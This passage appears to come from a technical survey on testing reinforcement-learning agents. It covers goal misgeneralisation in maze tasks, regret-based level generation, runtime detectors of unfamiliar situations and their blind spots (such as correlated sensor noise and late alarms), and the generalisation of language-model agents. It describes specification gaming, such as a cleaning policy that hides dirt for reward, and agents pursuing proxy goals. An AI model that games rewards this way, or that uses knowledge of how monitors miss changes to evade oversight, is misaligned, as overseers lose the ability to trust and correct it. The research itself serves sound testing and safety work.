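Before running the agent, a tester can check that the levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compared two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts, one that hid the dirt and one that carried it to a bin. Their proxy rewards were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but their rewards for the intended goal were 0.0 and 3.6. For the maze, a tester could write one policy that goes to the corner and one that goes to the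 cheese. Their returns should match in the training levels and differ clearly in the test levels.

### How a wrong goal can pass training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

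If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that passes training, pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, and loses more than β × C there. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. In non-distinguishing levels, it gets the best possible return. In distinguishing levels, it loses more than C but at most 1. Therefore:

loss in training ≤ α × 1

loss in deployment > β × C

For example, suppose 0.1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and the shortfall allowed in training is 0.01. The policy loses at most 0.001 in training, so it easily passes. If 95 percent of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.9, it loses more than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 in deployment.

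Testing on new levels from the training distribution would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 such levels has a 37 percent chance of containing no distinguishing level. Even if it contains one, that level lowers the average score by at most 0.001.

By the same reasoning, this policy loses more than α × C in training, so with these numbers training would reject it once α reaches 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 percent. A policy that pursues the proxy goal in only some of the distinguishing levels could still pass.

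The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Which goal an agent learns also depends on which is easier to learn. If α is zero, even perfect training may not prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If training can produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, it can produce one with the wrong goal.

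### Training against the worst levels

The environment-design algorithms that testers can borrow to find weaknesses are designed to train agents to minimise regret on the levels where it is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective is within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution.

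The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The policy observes the whole level, and the numbers of levels, states and actions are finite.
- The adversary, the program that picks the levels, can choose any level that occurs in deployment.
- The agent can train in distinguishing levels, and the reward there is correct.
- The adversary finds the highest possible regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

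A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. This holds even if nobody knows the proxy goal or which levels reveal it.

The guarantee therefore follows mostly from the assumptions, since a policy that is nearly optimal in every possible level can't do badly in deployment. Such a policy is hard to find. The assumption about reward may fail in practice, because a developer who wrote the reward with ordinary levels in mind may have made mistakes that matter only in unusual ones. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent can't see the whole level. For example, if two mazes look identical to the agent but need opposite turns, no policy can be optimal in both.

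### The maze experiments

Three tasks on a 13 by 13 grid tested these ideas. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish was the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. In distinguishing levels, which had 10 keys and 3 chests, doing so wasted time.

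The experiments compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Each regret-based method was tested with two estimates of regret, one based on the highest return ever achieved in the level and the other on the exact best possible return, calculated by a path-finding program. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent as comparisons.

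With random levels, agents still learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods prevented it with 1 percent distinguishing levels. ACCEL with the exact best return did well in all three tasks, even when only 0.001 percent of levels were distinguishing.

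Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failing agents had kept their skills. The agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they achieved the proxy goal more often as they achieved the intended goal less often, which is good evidence that they had learned the wrong goal.

In most cases, the adversary found the revealing levels and chose them far more often than they occurred in the training distribution. The exception was the key task when the adversary used the highest return so far to estimate the best possible return. An agent rarely does well by luck in a level with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the level seemed to have little regret. In this case, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

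When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner, and failed if they could not. Designers therefore don't have to name the proxy goal, but they do have to let the program change the feature that the proxy goal depends on.

An adversary that searched for low return instead of high regret failed here too. In the corner task, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 percent of the levels it stored.

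The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent don't apply to other tasks. In the dish task, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers used a single copy of each, even agents trained on random levels were fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal.

### Changing one thing at a time

If two features always occur together, watching an agent can't show which one it responds to. Déletang and colleagues therefore change one feature and keep the others fixed. In one of their mazes, the agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to reach a reward pill. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. They trained agent B on every combination of floor and side.

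Without any intervention, both agents nearly always found the pill. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. When they put it on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability of going left fell from 0.996 to 0.536. When they put it on the right, agent A went right with probability 0.473.

Agent A was following the floor, although these figures make it look as if it was guessing. The floor still matched the pill in about half the mazes, and the agent almost always succeeded in those. The two probabilities together imply that it found the pill only about 2 percent of the time when the floor and the pill disagreed. A test that set the floor independently of the pill confirmed that the agent was following the floor. At least 98.7 percent of the time, it went to the side that its floor had indicated in training. A report should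 therefore list matching and conflicting levels separately, because an average over both can make a wrong goal look like a lost skill.

A wrong goal may also leave the return unchanged. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a room with a key and a door that was sometimes already open. When the researchers opened the door, one agent still picked up the key with probability 0.996, and the other did so with probability 0.513. Both agents reached the reward behind an open door 99.5 percent of the time.

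### Whether the agent has a goal at all

One objection to these tests is that a "goal" is only an observer's description of what an agent does. The same behaviour fits many goals, and the training reward may not determine which one is right. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to look for lines, and training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered.

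One answer is to treat a goal as a hypothesis and compare it with a simpler explanation. Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability of a run τ in two ways:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over goals R of P(τ | R) · P(R)

p_device(τ) = the sum over fixed rules d of P(τ | d) · P(d)

If p_agent is higher on average and the reward is low, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. This test was applied in a small gridworld to runs constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The probability that a goal explained the behaviour was 0.9999 for runs that went straight to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 for runs that mostly wandered at random.

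The method separated these cases clearly, but they were easy. In a large environment, the calculation becomes impractical and sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

Another answer is to measure preferences without claiming that the agent contains a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

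P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent. A "goal" can therefore usefully summarise behaviour if it predicts choices the tester hasn't yet seen.

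An agent may also pursue the right goal with a mistaken idea of where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a language model's internal map of a gridworld from its activations. On average, about 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This is weak evidence that mistaken maps caused the errors, because many wrong moves would also be right on a random map, since two of the four directions in an open grid usually lead closer to any given goal.

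Goals and skills can also be hard to separate in agents that set their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that judging whether a target is reachable is a skill, and that misjudging this can lead an agent to choose a bad target. The paper argues that reducing these errors reduces both goal and skill failures.

### Looking for a proxy goal nobody has named

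A tester can detect a wrong goal without knowing what it is. Moving the pill was enough to show that agent A wasn't following it. Finding out what an agent follows instead can be much harder, as Déletang and colleagues acknowledge. It was easy to identify the floor as the cue in their small maze, but a more complex environment may have many possible cues.

A good starting point is to list everything that regularly accompanied reward in training and then break each link separately. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxy goals that they can learn more easily or achieve more often than the intended goal. For example, keys are a likely proxy for chests because the agent must collect a key before opening a chest.

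Varying a single feature over its whole range also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and tested agents with the cheese in 122 different places. A map of the results showed where each agent failed, including isolated failures in some agents that did well elsewhere. Similarly, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or shape to find out which features attracted an agent.

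In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour. General expectations about which features agents prefer therefore can't replace testing each agent. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the list of possible proxies should cover all of an agent's training, not just the last stage.

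A tester can also add objects that were useful elsewhere but are useless in the test. Arghal and colleagues told a language model to reach a goal square in a grid that had a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Some pickups may have been accidental, so a tester should compare the result with an identical grid that has no key.

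A policy that people can read may reveal a proxy goal more directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents a way to train policies as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation. If the tree for the maze never checks where the cheese is, the policy can't be following the cheese. Such a tree is easier to read when observations consist of a few named quantities than when they are camera images.

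## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the agent runs

In a test, the tester knows what has changed, but once an agent is in use, its environment may change without warning, and an ordinary policy will keep choosing actions as before. A detector is a separate program that monitors the agent and scores how unfamiliar each step is, so that a person or a safer program can take over.

At each step, a detector typically receives the state sₜ, the action aₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁, or sensor readings of them. It outputs a single score, which should be higher the less the step resembles normal operation. Developers fit the detector to recordings of the trained agent in normal conditions, so they don't need examples of the changes it should detect. They also choose a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

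Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal step above a random normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and it doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a step as abnormal.

### The policy's own confidence

A simpler idea is to use the policy's action probabilities and treat an undecided policy as a warning. Entropy measures how undecided it is:

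H(s) = − the sum over actions a of π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

The entropy of the policy's action probabilities is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy is a weak signal of unfamiliarity because training adjusts the probabilities only in situations the agent meets. In the key room, the agent might still try the yellow key with probability 0.99 on a door that the key no longer opens. Entropy can also be high in a familiar place, for example where two routes to the goal are equally short.

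Early detectors relied on uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) estimated the uncertainty of the network that predicts future reward. Training several networks on different samples of the data tended to give more reliable estimates than randomly switching off parts of one network. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of simple control tasks and corrupted the images in visual ones. It compared three uncertainty methods, and groups of networks again did best.

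Danesh and Fern published a broader benchmark in the same year, along with a detector that predicts future observations from past ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark includes sensors that become noisy, shut down, lose their calibration or drift, as well as changes to wind, gravity and the agent's body.

### Prediction error under a learned model

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM, which checks whether actions still have their usual effects. Five neural networks learn from normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. At every step, PEDM draws 200 predictions from each network and compares all 1,000 with what happened:

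score(t) = the minimum over predictions ŝ of (1/n) × the sum over i of (ŝᵢ − sₜ₊₁,ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of quantities in the state. Taking the minimum means that one accurate prediction is enough for a step to count as normal.

The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks with changes such as heavier bodies, distorted actions and a constant push. For severe changes, its average AUROC on each task was between 0.85 and 0.96. For changes of about 1 percent, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but those changes reduced the agents' reward by no more than 1 percent.

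Haider and colleagues also tried scoring each step by how much the predictions varied, without checking them against the actual outcome. On CartPole, this reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.49. They suspect that the networks often make similar, confident mistakes on unfamiliar states. Models of the environment can therefore be as overconfident as policies, and PEDM works better because it compares their predictions with what actually happens.

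### Why a smudged lens is hard to detect

A smudge on a camera lens might make every position reading 3 centimetres too low. PEDM would then start from the wrong reading, add the correct movement, and predict the next wrong reading almost exactly, so only the first smudged image would give a large prediction error.

The same reasoning applies to any noise that persists. Let Yₜ be the noise in a reading, σ² its variance, and ρ the correlation between neighbouring values. If a model predicts the next reading by adding the expected movement to the last one, the noise contributes Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ to its error, and

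Var(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Independent noise (ρ = 0) gives 2σ². Noise of the same size with ρ = 0.95 gives only 0.1σ², a twentieth as much.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with noise that was present from the start of each episode. At a random moment, the noise changed from independent at each step to correlated with its own value either one or two steps earlier. Its size stayed the same, so a detector had to detect the change from the correlation.

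In the simplest test, the observations consisted only of noise. A model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict the average, so its error depends only on the size of the noise, which didn't change. PEDM should therefore score 0.5, and it scored 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step.

PEDM did little better when the noise affected the observations in CartPole, Reacher (a simulated robot arm) and Acrobot (a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm). It averaged 0.59 over 18 settings. The exception was one-step correlation in Reacher, where it scored 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.51 for two-step correlation. The formula suggests that this difference arises because neighbouring noise values are still uncorrelated when noise depends only on its value two steps earlier, so the one-step error stays the same.

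### Features of a time window

The detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, DEXTER, looks at the last ten steps together. For each quantity in the state, it calculates 794 features of those ten values, such as their maximum, the number of peaks, and how strongly neighbouring values are correlated. A model called an isolation forest then scores the features, and DEXTER averages the scores:

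score(t) = (1/m) × the sum over quantities d of F_d(features of the last ten values of d)

Here m is the number of quantities and F_d is the isolation forest for quantity d. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the normal data at random values. A point that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score.

Even the average of the ten values shows why a window helps. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.32σ. With ρ = 0.95, the errors hardly cancel, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.92σ. A smudge that barely shows in the one-step error therefore makes the window's average vary almost three times as widely.

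DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the observations that were pure noise. Over the 18 settings, it averaged 0.83, compared with 0.59 for PEDM. When the noise altered the state itself instead of the observations, DEXTER averaged 0.70 and PEDM 0.57.

Some of DEXTER's other results are less convincing. Its AUROC on changes to CartPole's physics and actions averaged about 0.75 for minor changes and 0.62 for severe ones, although severe changes should be easier to detect. This may be because the researchers reported whichever was larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC, so a detector also got credit if its scores fell after the change.

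Scores can fall for reasons unrelated to the change. A CartPole episode starts with a short settling phase, and Haider and colleagues found that many detectors score this phase as more unusual than anything later. In their tests, a plain isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.23 for minor changes in CartPole, which would be 0.77 under the other rule. Part of DEXTER's 0.75 is therefore probably due to the start of the episode. The pure-noise test is the best evidence for DEXTER because it has no such phase.

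Most of the 794 features may be unnecessary. DEEDEE uses only two: the window's average and how close its latest value is to the others. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 settings with correlated noise and took about 2 seconds to train instead of 20 minutes. However, it needs 100 extra episodes for tuning.

### A running sum of small deviations

A change may raise a detector's scores by too little to stand out at any one step. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds up the small differences:

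Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the score at step t and Ā is the average score in normal runs. An alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. Many versions also subtract a small constant at each step, so that chance variation in normal runs doesn't build up.

For example, suppose normal scores average 0.50 and typically vary by 0.10, and a change raises the average to 0.53. The change is almost impossible to detect from a single score. After 100 steps, though, it has added about 3 to the sum of the scores, while independent random variation would typically shift the sum by about 1.

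Nasvytis and colleagues combined this sum with DEXTER and set the threshold so that about 1 percent of normal episodes would raise an alarm. On pure noise, the alarm came after an average of 20 steps when the noise had one-step correlation and 28 when it had two-step correlation. With PEDM's scores, the same rule raised no alarm before the episodes ended.

### Nine changes to one lunar lander

Studies of detectors have often used different tasks and changes, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench and used it to test eight detectors on the same nine changes. The agent was a single DQN policy for LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land using three engines. The state consists of eight numbers that describe the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground.

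The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal runs. For each change, they then scored 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the change starting a third of the way through. This left 334 steps to detect it.

Five of the changes affect only the sensor readings, so a program can add them to a recording of a normal flight. The other four affect the engines or the craft's movement, and editing a recording can't reproduce them. For example, if the craft starts to move further at each step, the agent fires different engines, and the craft reaches places it never reached in the recording. The researchers therefore introduced these four changes while the agent was flying.

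An edited recording doesn't show how the agent would react to bad readings. If the readings had arrived late during the flight, the agent would probably have steered badly, and that flight might be easier to recognise as abnormal than the edited recording.

The table shows the best detector for each change. The last column gives the share of normal steps that this detector would wrongly flag with its threshold set to catch 95 percent of the steps after the change.

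| Change | Applied | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | To a recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero | To a recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | To a recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings shifted to a new range | To a recording | Density | 0.997 | 1% |
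| Readings that arrive late | To a recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Engine control that sticks | Live | Density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Larger movement at every step | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |
| Movement that grows gradually | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |

The time-series detector, like DEXTER, uses statistics from a recent window. The density detector gives a high score to states unlike those in normal runs. It did best on the sticking control because that fault quickly took the craft to unusual places, so this result doesn't show it can identify a faulty engine.

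Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier, and they follow one another in the normal order. The main clue is that they don't match the agent's current actions. PEDM takes those actions into account, unlike a detector that looks only at states.

The score of 0.636 may understate the detectors' performance, because OOD-RL-Bench counts every step after the change as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the engine fired in 30 percent of steps, a detector that recognised all of those and guessed on the rest would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

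How well a detector works also depends heavily on the size of the change. PEDM's score of 0.927 for larger movements comes from a test where the craft moved 2.2 times as far per step as it should. When the craft moved only 15 percent further than it should, PEDM scored 0.608.

### Scores that rise during normal flights

A detector can appear to work just because its scores rise during every episode. In an extreme case, a detector that outputs only the step number would get a perfect AUROC when its scores before and after the change are compared, because every step after the change has a higher number than every step before it.

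Mittag and colleagues control for this by pairing each changed run with a normal run that has the same random seed. For instance, they compare the score at step 300 of the changed run with scores from the same late period of the normal run, rather than with scores from before the change. The step-number detector would then get 0.5.

This control had the largest effect on a detector called Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar paths move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. When the researchers labelled the last two thirds of normal flights as abnormal, although nothing had changed, the detector still scored 0.812. PEDM's average fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

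*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments, and 8 of them seemed to detect changes in normal runs. In a pilot study with one policy and no control for time, giving a detector the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. The gain was 0.01 with the control and ten policies per environment.

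### A good ranking and a late alarm

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks steps, but not when it would raise an alarm. The table gives averages over all nine changes in OOD-RL-Bench, with AUROC controlled for time.

| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | An outcome far from every prediction | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a recent window | 0.839 | 49 |
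| Density | Few similar states in normal runs | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models that predict different outcomes | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | A state that a network compresses and rebuilds badly | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | A state far from the average, given the normal spread | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar paths that separate unusually fast | 0.539 | 262 |
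| CUSUM | Small deviations that add up | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM ranked steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 of the 334 available steps, with runs without an alarm counted as 334. For the change that depended on the main engine, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

The cause was its threshold, which was the highest score PEDM had given to any step in a set of normal runs. This threshold becomes harder to exceed as developers collect more normal data, because a larger sample usually contains a higher maximum. Haider and colleagues had seen the same problem with HalfCheetah, whose episodes are much longer than those of their other tasks.

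A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In the study with six environments, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5 percent of normal steps would exceed it, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. That study averaged over a different set of changes, so the two delays are not directly comparable. Even an alarm that went off at random in 5 percent of steps would have an average delay of only about 19 steps, and it would go off about 50 times in a normal episode of 1,000 steps. The comparison with a random alarm is rough because real false alarms often come in bursts, but it shows why a report should give the delay and the false-alarm rate together.

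The right detector depends on the use. When the lander's movements became larger, the time-series detector raised an alarm after 27 steps and PEDM after 297, although their AUROCs were similar (0.899 and 0.927). Another approach, used in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), is to choose the threshold by a method with a statistical guarantee.

### Beyond LunarLander

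Results from one policy in one environment are weak evidence for a general ranking of detectors. The study with six environments provides more evidence, and it also introduced a new detector, ACTI. ACTI compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another reconstructs it backwards. It then measures how far the result is from normal at that point in the episode and averages this over the last 20 steps. ACTI's average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER.

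Using only the forward model, without the backward model, gave about the same AUROC and slightly earlier alarms, so the researchers recommend this simpler version. For medium-sized changes, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.04. Correcting for the point in the episode added about 0.01, but this correction may not be possible for a robot that runs continuously, without fixed episodes.

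These averages cover only four changes: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, readings shifted to a new range, and controls that stick. The best detectors in OOD-RL-Bench had already scored above 0.9 on all four. ACTI's main advantage was on the weakest versions of these changes, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. On delayed readings in LunarLander, ACTI scored only about 0.68, no better than PEDM had in the earlier test.

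### Unfamiliar or harmful

An agent can still perform well in a situation that a detector correctly flags as unfamiliar. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, point out that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that a safety monitor shouldn't intervene if the policy can still do its task. In the 2023 tests of PEDM, for example, it detected severe changes to CartPole's physics and actions with an AUROC of 0.96, but these changes reduced the agent's reward by only 2 percent. Stopping the agent at every alarm would probably have reduced the reward more.

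Agents can also fail without triggering an alarm. Many of the failures that search methods find are on rare levels from the training distribution, so a detector of unfamiliar situations may not flag them. Detectors can miss harmful changes too. When a sensor in CartPole slowly drifted, the average return fell from 500 to 468, but PEDM's AUROC was only 0.57.

A detector is most useful in a test when the tester records its alarms together with the agent's results. Failures without an alarm are the most serious, because in real use nobody would know to step in. Alarms in episodes where the agent succeeds show how often the detector would interrupt useful work. When the agent fails after an alarm, the tester should check how much time there was to act, since a detector that takes 272 steps to raise an alarm is useless if the craft crashes after 60.

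The fallback that an alarm triggers matters as much as the alarm's timing. Haider and colleagues note that the fallback can be to do nothing in some applications, while others need a more sophisticated policy. A car can slow down in an unfamiliar situation, but a lander that switches off its engines in mid-air will fall. To find out whether detection makes an agent safer, a tester has to let the alarm trigger the fallback and compare the results with those of the same agent running without it.

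## Unfamiliar environments for language-model agents

Testing an agent in unfamiliar conditions requires knowing what it has encountered before, which is hard to establish for an agent built on a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text from a vast collection that they mostly don't disclose. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks such as buying a product from a simulated website, in which the agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action.

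The working blue key was clearly out of distribution for the gridworld agent. A tester who describes the same room in words to a language model can't claim this, because its training data probably includes many stories and game guides in which one key fails and another works.

Testers can still control the reinforcement learning. They usually train a model in one environment, test it in others, and compare it with the same model before this training.

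### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They used five text environments: WebShop (a shopping site), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a gridworld). The table shows the larger model's scores out of 100, averaged over repeated attempts at each task.

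| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

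When agents were trained in one environment and tested in another, scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairings. The average gain was 3.44 points, compared with about 41 points in the environment used for training. Without the tests in BabyAI, where training in every other environment helped, the average gain falls to 1.65 points.

New tasks in a familiar environment were much easier. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

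The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, a gain of 18.48 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details.

The worst result came from training in BabyAI and testing in WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on this list and then chose actions badly without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. A tester could check the explanation by hiding the list during training in BabyAI or by adding one to WebShop. If it is right, either change should reduce the drop in score.

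Training in a more helpful environment first did not prevent the damage. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. By contrast, a model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, down from 86.50. A developer who retests only the training environments could therefore miss a large loss elsewhere.

### Which training environments do less harm

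In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties of a training environment that help in other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). In their main comparison, the average success rate in the other three environments fell, whichever one they trained in. The table gives these averages in percent, calculated from the published success rates.

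| Trained in | Before | After | After training with irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 24.8 | 22.5 | Not reported |
| Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

Liu and colleagues link the smaller losses to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task needs. They measure the reading by the average number of characters in a state description, and the planning by the average length of a run, counting failed runs as the maximum of 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban have long descriptions and long runs. WebShop's runs are shorter, at 33.9 steps, and ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long as the others'.

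The realism of the training environment mattered less. ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks, but training in ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld from 18 to 10 percent. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, cut it only to 13 percent.

Four environments are too few to establish either property as a cause, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They got stronger evidence by changing one of the properties. In half of the training runs, they kept the task the same but added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. This almost eliminated the loss from training in WebShop but recovered only about a point after training in Sokoban or ALFWorld.

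The extra text made descriptions longer and more varied, so the gain may come from variety rather than length. Training with one fixed paragraph of irrelevant text would help separate the two.

These tests measure forgetting as well as generalisation. Before the reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had trained the model on example runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, because it could hardly do some of the tasks otherwise. Only Sokoban was missing from the examples. The comparison below shows how this earlier training affected the model when they used reinforcement learning in WebShop.

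| Tested in | Without the example runs | With the example runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (in the examples) | 25.8 to 10.8 percent | 21.9 to 17.0 percent |
| Sokoban (not in the examples) | 12.5 to 12.8 percent | 14.1 to 9.0 percent |

The examples protected a skill they covered but left another more likely to deteriorate. The same reinforcement learning can have different effects on models with different training histories, so a test report should list every known stage of training. Differences in training history may also partly explain why Liu and colleagues found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found gains, although the two groups also used different models.

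### Distance from the training problems

A tester can measure how far each test is from the training data instead of sorting tests into familiar and unfamiliar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on single questions, mostly in mathematics, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They converted the text of each problem into a list of numbers so they could compare problems, as Faldor and colleagues did with generated tasks. They chose 2,000 problems that lay close together from a set of 44,785 and trained Qwen2.5 models on them by reinforcement learning. They then sorted other problems into five groups by distance from the training problems and tested the models on 80 from each group.

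| Distance from the training problems | Change in accuracy, 3B model | Change in accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The losses are weak evidence on their own, since 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. The steady decline is more convincing. If distance made no difference, five groups would fall in exactly this order about once in 120 times.

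This method measures distance only from the problems used in reinforcement learning, so a problem in the farthest group may still be common in the text the model was trained on earlier. The distance also depends on the program that converts the texts.

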